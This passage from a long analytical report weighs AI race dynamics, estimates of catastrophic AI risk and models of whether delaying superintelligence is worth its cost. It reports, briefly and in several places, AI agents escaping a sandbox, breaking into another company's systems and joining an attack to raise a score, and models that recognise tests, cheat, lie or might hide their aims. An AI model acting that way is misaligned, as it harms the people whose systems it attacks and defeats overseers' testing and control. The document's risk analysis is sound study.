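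Two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team, Joe Benton explained his decision in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He writes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, because "the cost of falling behind is too high". He says many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

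People who resign in protest are not typical of a company's staff. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and stayed, is in some ways a better witness, since he had more to lose by speaking. Nolan quotes him, in a personal capacity, as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. None of the three measured how much safety work competition prevents. Coxon also had a different complaint about OpenAI. He thought its staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and people who underestimate a danger will take too little care even without a rival.

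Both companies did sometimes pause training. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September the company paused again after the sandbox escape. Anthropic also held up some training while it investigated its own models' break-ins, according to Nolan. In mid-September, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported Altman as saying that shifting OpenAI's focus to safety would have a cost but be worth it.

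The pauses show that competition does not override every other concern. But they were short and followed failures that the companies could hardly ignore. The September pause lasted 11 days, about 2% of the 18 months in Gan's example. OpenAI also told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, ten days after the report of its first pause. A pause in training may also set a company back less than it seems to, because it can free computing power for customers. OpenAI was short of computing power in September, when it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

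Siddiqui also reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies but that agreement might be hard to reach. In November, OpenAI complained that it had to make safety decisions without knowing its rivals' standards. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams instead do not know how *capable* their rivals are. A company that cannot tell how *careful* its rivals are may assume the worst, and the players in the experiment took more risks when their opponents did.

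By September OpenAI was, in the words of an Axios headline, "begging for someone to slow the AI race" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company could make such a request out of self-interest, because common rules would relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Fudenberg and Koh mention another explanation from critics, that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Companies would make the same public requests whether they wanted relief from that pressure or protection from competitors, so it would be more informative to see whether they supported rules that burdened them more than newcomers.

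### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". On his account, one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and others adopt it to avoid losing staff, customers or good publicity. The term doesn't refer to building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

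Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that his strategy works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

A rival has a commercial reason to copy a practice if the staff, customers and reputation it gains are worth more than the speed it loses. Publishing a safety technique or a risk report barely slows a developer, so such practices should spread easily. Holding back a finished model for six months is a much larger sacrifice, and a reputation for care would have to be very valuable to make up for it. The race to the top is therefore likely to be weakest at encouraging delay, which is what the case against haste most needs.

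The adoption of outside evaluators is the best recent example in Amodei's favour. Anthropic committed to giving them employee-like access, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to place assessors inside the company. But the White House had called for similar steps across the industry in September, and both companies were under pressure after the summer's incidents, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI. Evaluators also slow a company down very little unless it has to wait for their approval.

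Other evidence counts against Amodei. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. Amodei still writes that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but a statement of intent is easier to abandon than a written pledge.

A company's restraint influences its rivals only if they expect it to last. According to UChicago Harris, a company that could credibly commit to more safety and a slower pace should lead its competitors to slow down too, but in Gan's model they might not. If one of *N* companies holds back slightly, the others slow down only when the winner's prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each surviving company keeps whether or not it wins. With two companies this is always true. With three, the prize must be more than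 three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. Even when rivals respond to a larger sacrifice, they match only part of it.

A careful company must also make up for the risk it adds by joining the race. In Gan's example, a third company raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To bring the chance back to 53%, the company would have to cut the industry's total hazard by about 45% through its good example. This figure depends on the model's assumption that the third company is no more careful than the others, but it shows how much influence a careful company may need.

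Amodei would have strong evidence for his view if a leading company gave up months of its lead to match a rival's precautions before any law or public scandal forced it to, and kept doing so after losing customers because of the delay. If he is right, the share of computing power used for safety and the time companies spend testing a finished model before they use it should also rise across the industry as competition intensifies. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure. Benton doubts there will be the political will to restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier.

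## How large the risk is

Gan assumed a figure for the risk, but people who have tried to estimate the real risk disagree enormously. Some put it well below 1%, while Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

### What a probability of catastrophe means

An airline passenger's chance of dying in a crash is estimated from the fraction of flights that are fatal. Nobody can work out such a frequency for superintelligence, because nobody has built a superintelligent AI. A probability of catastrophe is therefore a degree of belief. Someone who gives a probability of 10% thinks catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

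Degrees of belief have to obey some rules. Nobody can consistently think extinction more likely than "extinction or permanent disempowerment", and new evidence should change a person's estimate. But two people's estimates are comparable only if they concern the same event. Estimates of what many researchers call "P(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, differ in what counts as doom, in the deadline, and in whether they assume that someone builds superintelligence. A person who sees a 50% chance that superintelligence will exist by 2070, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, could honestly answer 10%, or 20% if they assume it is built.

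### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by Carlsmith contains one of the most explicit calculations of the risk. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by seeking power their developers never meant them to have. The systems need not be superintelligent, but they must outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. They must also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

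These are his figures from 2021, each of which assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
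| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, in *leaving open philanthropy going to anthropic*, he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This claim is broader than his original one because it has no deadline and does not specify power-seeking.

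The total depends heavily on the third and fifth premises, about which Carlsmith was very unsure. On the third, he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems before deployment, but that a system might hide its aims or a company might deploy it anyway. On the fifth, he thought people might well recover control after a trillion dollars of damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. If both premises are half as likely as he thought, the total falls to 1.3%. If both are twice as likely, it rises to 20.6%. Two people who agree on the other four premises can differ by a factor of 16. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

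The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than in 2021. Companies compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and some of OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. Treating both premises as certain raises Carlsmith's estimate to 9.9%, about double his original figure. Progress in capabilities can't raise it further by itself, so any further increase has to come from doubts about alignment or control. The early arrival of such agents may add to those doubts, because one of Carlsmith's reasons for hope was that researchers might have 50 years to learn how to control a system's objectives.

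Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also mislead. People hesitate to call anything 99% likely, so a longer list tends to produce a lower estimate. When they judge later premises, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. In a world where power-seeking systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, the usual safeguards have evidently failed, and the next step should look more likely than it does now. But a short list can hide necessary steps. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he had become so used to the six-premise version that this was a weak check.

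### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They find four main ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that lead it to leave people alone.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy them.

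Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. In a strongly optimistic case, each has a 90% chance of working, given that those before it have failed, so the chance of destruction is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. In a pessimistic case, each has a 10% chance of working, and the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues think the strongly optimistic case is unreasonable because each way of surviving faces serious obstacles. For a ban to work, for example, countries would have to agree on the danger and then resist the rewards of breaking the ban. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that scientific barriers or bans will prevent extremely powerful AI. To put the risk below 5%, they would also have to be more than 75% confident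 that good goals or oversight would save people if such AI were built.

This figure isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years rather than the period to 2070, and they include destruction by terrorists using AI. They count a drastic, lasting fall in population as a failure to survive, but they don't count a future in which AI rules while people keep their freedom in private life.

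The two methods tend to err in opposite directions. Carlsmith's total is too low if there are routes to catastrophe that his premises leave out. Cappelen and colleagues' totals are too high if there are ways of surviving that they leave out, such as several hostile AIs holding one another in check. One more way of surviving with a 50% chance of working would halve any of their totals.

Whether the four failures are independent matters even more. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is careful, in which case each safeguard fails 20% of the time, or careless, in which case each fails 80% of the time. Each safeguard then fails half the time on average, which suggests a risk of 6.25%. But the true chance that all four fail is

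(0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴)/2 = 20.6%.

The method allows for this in principle, because each figure is supposed to assume that the earlier safeguards have failed. In this example, the correct chances of failure are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%. Using 50% for all four would ignore that each failure is evidence of a careless world. Competition between companies is a plausible common cause of these failures, since it makes a ban harder and leaves less time for both alignment and oversight.

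A visible failure of one safeguard can also make others more likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city. Nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and a more powerful AI destroys humanity in 2040. Without the safety system, the loss of the city might have led to a ban. The public reaction to the July 2026 attack may have strengthened other safeguards in a similar way. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let disasters happen.

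The long time span that Cappelen and colleagues consider makes oversight look especially weak. A 0.1% risk each year adds up to a 63% chance of destruction over a thousand years. But if the yearly risk started at 0.1% and fell by 5% each year, the total would never exceed about 2%. They doubt that the risk would fall so steadily, because every new capability could bring another dangerous period. The estimated risk therefore depends much less on the length of time than on their assumption that dangerous periods will keep recurring.

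### What experts and forecasters say

In its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four different wordings, according to its *FAQ*. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. An outcome with that specific cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any cause. Different researchers answered the narrower and broader questions, so individuals were not necessarily inconsistent, but wording alone can apparently double an estimate. Estimates also varied widely among researchers. In the same survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement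 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the AI Impacts survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity, and reports critics' complaint that apocalyptic scenarios distract from present harms. Another objection is that asking people for the probability of extinction suggests the idea to them. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) contrasts the AI Impacts survey with one from University College London, which used open-ended questions and found that only about 3% of researchers worried about existential risk. The two results are compatible, however, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still mention job losses or misinformation first when asked what worries them.

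It is also unclear who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many people highly skilled in machine learning know little about the central ideas of AI safety. People who know those ideas well may have studied them because they were already worried. Carlsmith acknowledges this about his own friends and colleagues, and says it probably biases him in ways he cannot fully correct.

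The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was designed to reduce such biases by having AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting ordinary events, argue with each other for months. The median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The groups remained far apart after the discussion. The superforecasters' record is a weaker reason to prefer their figure because they did badly on AI itself. They had given AI only about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists about 9%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups therefore underestimated progress, but this doesn't show which of them was closer on extinction.

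A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), consulted 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's reasons between rounds. Assuming nobody took additional precautions, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design or spreading copies of itself. Assuming practical precautions were taken, the estimates for all 24 risks were still above 5%.

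These numbers refer to much smaller events than the others do, though they sound far more alarming. A catastrophe was defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina alone cost about $160 billion. The risks also overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under two headings. If the risks were independent, the figures would imply about an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030, which few of the experts can have meant. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

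Disagreement about the risk seems to come more from different expectations than from different values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on a popular podcast. The AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. LeCun expects developers to find countermeasures as problems arise, such as AI assistants that block manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software that never had a fault. Evidence about whether people can recover from failures could in principle bring such views closer. But Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, in which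 small groups of opposing experts worked together for months, produced little agreement.

### The case for near certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate applies only if someone builds superintelligence, which they hope governments will prevent. In Cappelen and colleagues' terms, Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban could save humanity, but good goals and oversight almost certainly could not.

Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, summarise the reasons. They say that it is difficult to give an AI a chosen goal, that there is no second chance, and that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and models still cheat on tasks and lie. They add that a superintelligence might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival.

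These are good reasons not to feel safe, but they don't make destruction nearly certain. If extremely powerful AI exists, and good goals and oversight each have a 10% chance of saving people, the chance of destruction is 81%. For it to exceed 98%, neither can have much more than a 1% chance. Not knowing how to make AI safe doesn't show that the chances are that low, because people could be lucky. For destruction to be nearly certain, training would have to produce lethal goals almost every time. Training strongly favours some goals over others, but nobody knows which ones it would favour in a superintelligence. Today's models are mixed evidence, since some agents joined the July attack while others refused. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that good behaviour in weak systems proves little about strong ones, but then bad behaviour in weak systems also proves less. Reasonable estimates therefore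 vary widely, and some are very high.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Actuaries can estimate the risk of a car accident from data on millions of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics. People estimating AI risk have no similar past cases or established theory to work from, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider their estimates to be only feelings expressed as numbers.

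A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimates for unlikely disasters are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many such disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.01%. It would take about 300 independent cases without a disaster to reject the 1% figure with 95% confidence, and we cannot observe 300 independent cases of extinction risk. Carlsmith concedes much of this, saying that his premises are too imprecise for real forecasting and that readers should hold his numbers "very lightly". He gives them because "significant risk" could mean 1% to one reader and 50% to another.

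The objection applies equally to low estimates. Swoboda and colleagues report that Melanie Mitchell has called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". "Very unlikely" is an estimate, not just a criticism of the evidence like "speculative", so it needs as much support as Carlsmith's estimate does. If no estimate can be trusted, nobody can justifiably assume that the risk is negligible.

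In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Rose Hadshar assessed the evidence for each step without multiplying probabilities. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in their objectives, but no public examples of misaligned AI seeking power outside artificial settings. She called the overall evidence concerning but inconclusive, and thought it hard to be very confident either that the risk was large or that it did not exist.

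The earlier steps of the argument have become stronger since then, but the step from serious damage to permanent loss of control remains mostly a matter of judgement. One condition in her review was that some systems would identify themselves as AIs and distinguish training from use. Models now often recognise tests, though not always correctly. The July attack came close to the behaviour that was missing in 2023, though the agents were mostly pursuing a better score rather than lasting power. There is still no direct evidence that such behaviour would grow into permanent disempowerment.

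Being unsure which estimate to trust does not justify using the lowest one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that Cappelen and colleagues' strongly optimistic case is right and a 10% chance that the pessimistic one is. Their overall estimate should be

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 65.6% = 6.6%.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the case they think is probably wrong. To reach a very low estimate of the overall risk, a person needs strong grounds for rejecting the pessimistic case, not just a better argument for the optimistic one.

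### How small a risk would still justify caution

Most practical decisions about AI don't depend on whether extinction is nearly certain. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

Jones puts the value to Americans of avoiding a 1% risk of death at $34 trillion. On that basis, a $10 billion testing programme that removed a tenth of the risk from AI would be worth its cost to Americans if the total risk were above roughly 0.003%, or one in 34,000. Even in the strongly optimistic case, the risk is one in 10,000, which is above that threshold.

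This calculation counts only Americans alive today. It does not multiply a tiny probability by the value of all future generations, which could make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. By the same method, Americans should pay only $3.4 million in total to remove a one-in-a-billion risk.

More expensive precautions need a larger risk to justify them. A measure that cost Americans $1 trillion would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points to be worth it. That is impossible if the total risk is only 0.01%. If the total is 5%, as Carlsmith first estimated, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough.

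## Whether delay is worth its cost

Most precautions against AI cost money, but delay may also lead to deaths. If superintelligence could cure fatal diseases, some people who die during a delay would have lived had its developers moved faster. Anyone who thinks haste is unwise needs an answer to this argument. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to establish the case for caution, has pressed it hardest.

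### What people lose by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year. Bostrom expects a superintelligence with the right goals could cure disease and restore old people to youthful health. It could also help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, so delay would leave people exposed to those dangers for longer.

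Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, when refusing it is also dangerous. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play stays safe. He also argues that death from old age is as irreversible for the person who dies as extinction would be.

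Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could reverse ageing, or how soon. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. But even if cures took ten years to arrive after a launch, launching a year later would still make them all arrive a year later.

### Launching now or never

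Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Let *T*₀ be the number of years an average person can expect to live without it, *T*₁ the number with it if all goes well, and *p* the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives people (1 − *p*) × *T*₁ years on average, so it raises life expectancy when

*p* < 1 − *T*₀/*T*₁.

He sets *T*₀ at 40, because life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For *T*₁, he supposes that medicine permanently gives everyone the death rate of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. A person would then live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). The threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

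This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, *T*₁ would be 60 and the threshold would fall to 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were twice as good as life today.

A threshold of 97% applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching, so it doesn't justify haste. A patient with no other hope might accept a 97% chance of dying in surgery, but should still wait a month for a surgeon who could reduce it to 50%.

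### Whether to wait another year

Suppose that launching now carries a risk *p*, and that a year of safety work would lower it to *p*′. Let *m* be the share of people who die in an ordinary year. If developers launch now, a person's chance of reaching the long life afterwards is 1 − *p*. If they wait, the person has to survive the year and then the launch, and the chance is (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*′). Ignoring the small value of the extra year itself, waiting is better when

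*p* − *p*′ > *m*(1 − *p*′).

Since *p*′ is usually close to *p*, delay is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than about *m*(1 − *p*) per year. This threshold is slightly less than *m* because the launch might have killed some of the people who die while waiting.

With 62 million deaths a year among a little over 8 billion people, *m* is about 0.75%. If *p* is 20%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.75% × 0.8, or 0.6 percentage points. A cut from 20% to 19% would therefore be enough. On average, it would save about 82 million people from dying in a catastrophe, while about 50 million others would miss the long life they would otherwise have had.

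Bostrom's own model requires a much larger fall, of about two points. He assumes that everyone has the same constant chance of dying each year and an average of 40 years left, which means that one person in 40 dies annually. The actual figure is about one in 130, because most people are young or middle-aged and most deaths occur in old age. His simplification more than triples the number of deaths expected in the first year of waiting.

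His full formula also counts the year of ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. If *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, and safety work reduces the risk at a rate *r*, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

With Bostrom's death rates, this gives the following delays:

| Risk if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
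|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Fast progress on safety shortens the best wait before launch because the work is soon done. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. So an immediate launch is best under the formula when the risk is 50% and safety work removes only 1% of that risk a year.

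The best delay depends heavily on the death rate. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, it is eight months at Bostrom's rate and about 11 years at the actual rate of 0.75%. Eleven years is somewhat too high, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, someone who accepts Bostrom's whole approach could reasonably conclude that we should delay superintelligence for most of a decade.

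Several of Bostrom's refinements also lengthen the wait. If people care 3% less about each later year, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. People may also value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. Bostrom notes that few would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and he allows for this by assuming mild risk aversion. A better quality of life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point, because once the future is attractive enough, the wait depends on the chance of reaching it.

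The best delay also depends on who is choosing. If the risk starts at 20%, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year should agree to wait that year only if the risk would fall by at least four points, while a drop of about 0.06 points should be enough for a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to hurry, and that a society that gives priority to the worst off should probably launch sooner.

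### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom expects AI safety to improve fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then examine the real system, test it and use it to help with the research. Before that, they have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. He expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fairly rapid progress for about a year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

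He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full deployment, often for some months or a few years. Suppose the risk is 20%, a year of work before AGI would remove a twentieth of it, and a year of work afterwards would remove half. The later year would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Adding the earlier year would cut it to 9.5%, and that 0.5-point reduction is smaller than the 0.7 points lost to ordinary deaths during the year. If work before AGI removed a tenth of the risk instead, the earlier year would cut it by 1 point and would also be worthwhile.

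The weak point of this advice is that catastrophe in Bostrom's model can occur only at launch. But researchers have to run an AGI to study it, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test in July 2026. A pause after a dangerous system has been built could therefore be the most dangerous period. Moving fast before the pause also leaves fewer intermediate systems in which to find faults, and it relies on developers to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping.

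Bostrom also considers letting the launch date depend on test results. Developers would launch early if the system kept passing its tests and wait if it kept failing. This flexibility has what economists call option value, because developers can put off the decision until they have more information. In his example, the tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They would be even less informative if the system could recognise them and change its behaviour in response.

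He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. If chips and algorithms kept improving while AI development stopped, capabilities might leap ahead when it resumed. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, and a temporary halt might become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### If future generations count

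All these calculations consider only people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took an impersonal view, on which future people also matter, and concluded that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, so the cut would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

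The waiting condition still applies on this view, but *m* becomes the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1% and the risk from AI is 20%, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points a year. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about 29 years, assuming a successful superintelligence would end the other dangers.

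Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out future generations and says he may analyse their interests in later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone, since politicians may act on the published part alone. Häggström had earlier been uneasy about calculations that do count future generations, too. Bostrom once calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, and Häggström wrote in 2016 that he did not want decision-makers to take this literally.

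Few people hold either view without qualification. Governments spend far more on today's citizens than on people who will live in a thousand years, yet most of us would think it a loss if humanity ended with us, even if we had all lived long and happy lives. If we give that loss any real weight, we should favour a longer delay than the ones in Bostrom's tables.

### Consent and what people want

Whoever launches superintelligence decides for everybody, unlike a heart patient, who decides about his own operation. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and instead proposes informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

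Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, including dying people who would gladly accept the risk. This is a good reply to a demand for unanimity, but it is weaker against Häggström's proposal, because people who want to hurry would also get a vote.

He also doubts that people want what Bostrom's model assumes. He suspects most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom does cite a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. Bostrom takes this as evidence that old people value extra life. It also suggests that people are reluctant to trade much of the life they have for a better one.

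Bostrom's now-or-never test has a further difficulty. In a footnote, he says that *p* can stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill, as well as for the chance that it kills everyone. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would therefore pass the test, because the average is 42 years a person, which is more than 40. Hardly anyone would approve of such a launch, so a higher average life expectancy is evidently not enough to justify gambling with other people's lives.

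### How much risk wealth and longer lives could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. Running the AI for one more year therefore raises consumption by 10%, while the 1% risk is equivalent to losing about 6% of consumption. Running it is worthwhile until people are so rich that they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

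How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, which means a risk aversion coefficient of 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold first. This takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, having gained 57% and accepted a 4% risk. And if the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% from the start, so nobody should run the AI at all.

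Jones then supposes that the whole danger comes at once, when people start using the AI. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| What AI brings | Risk aversion of about 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

For fairly cautious people, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of catastrophe, because money can improve their lives only so much. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower chance of dying from other causes directly offsets the chance of dying in a catastrophe. The argument for haste therefore depends much more on medical advances than on prosperity.

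The argument against delay would lose much of its force if people could get the medical advances another way, such as from narrower AI systems built for drug research. Bostrom largely agrees. He writes that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, because waiting that long would then lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now.

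Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the risk that Jones's model accepts. With infinite consumption, a risk aversion of 2 and no medical gains, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But this calculation, too, compares using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower, and someone who cares about all those generations has the most to gain from waiting.

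In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) weigh faster growth against several ways a misaligned AI might end humanity. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for everyone would spend a great deal to reduce the danger, and might give up the technology if some danger remained. This changes only if there is no limit to how much consumption can improve life, and even then the planner would spend heavily on safety. They add that the decision will probably fall to a few politicians and company heads, whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk.

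### Adopting AI while its harms are uncertain

The case for going slowly can also hold for AI that threatens nobody's survival. Suppose a school system could adopt an AI tutor for ten years. There is an 80% chance that the tutor is good and brings a benefit of 10 a year, and a 20% chance that it harms learning and costs 10 a year. Adopting it now is worth 60 on average, yet waiting may be better:

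| Situation | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Schools cannot go back, and the truth comes out within a year anyway | 60 | 72 |
| Schools can go back, and the truth comes out within a year anyway | 78 | 72 |
| Schools cannot go back, and only using the tutor reveals the truth | 60 | 54 |

In the top row, schools that wait give up one good year to avoid the chance of ten bad ones. Waiting has no such advantage if schools can reverse their decision or if nobody learns anything in the meantime.

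Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which a new technology raises growth in every sector that adopts it but may turn out to be very harmful, in which case some sectors will be unable to give it up. People learn about the danger simply as time passes. In the main example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still to come has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best course is to start with the sectors where harm would be smallest and speed up adoption as confidence grows, reaching full adoption after about 40 years.

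In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best pace of adoption is slower if the technology improves faster, and full adoption then takes almost 60 years. This is partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a short delay hardly affects it. But when the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

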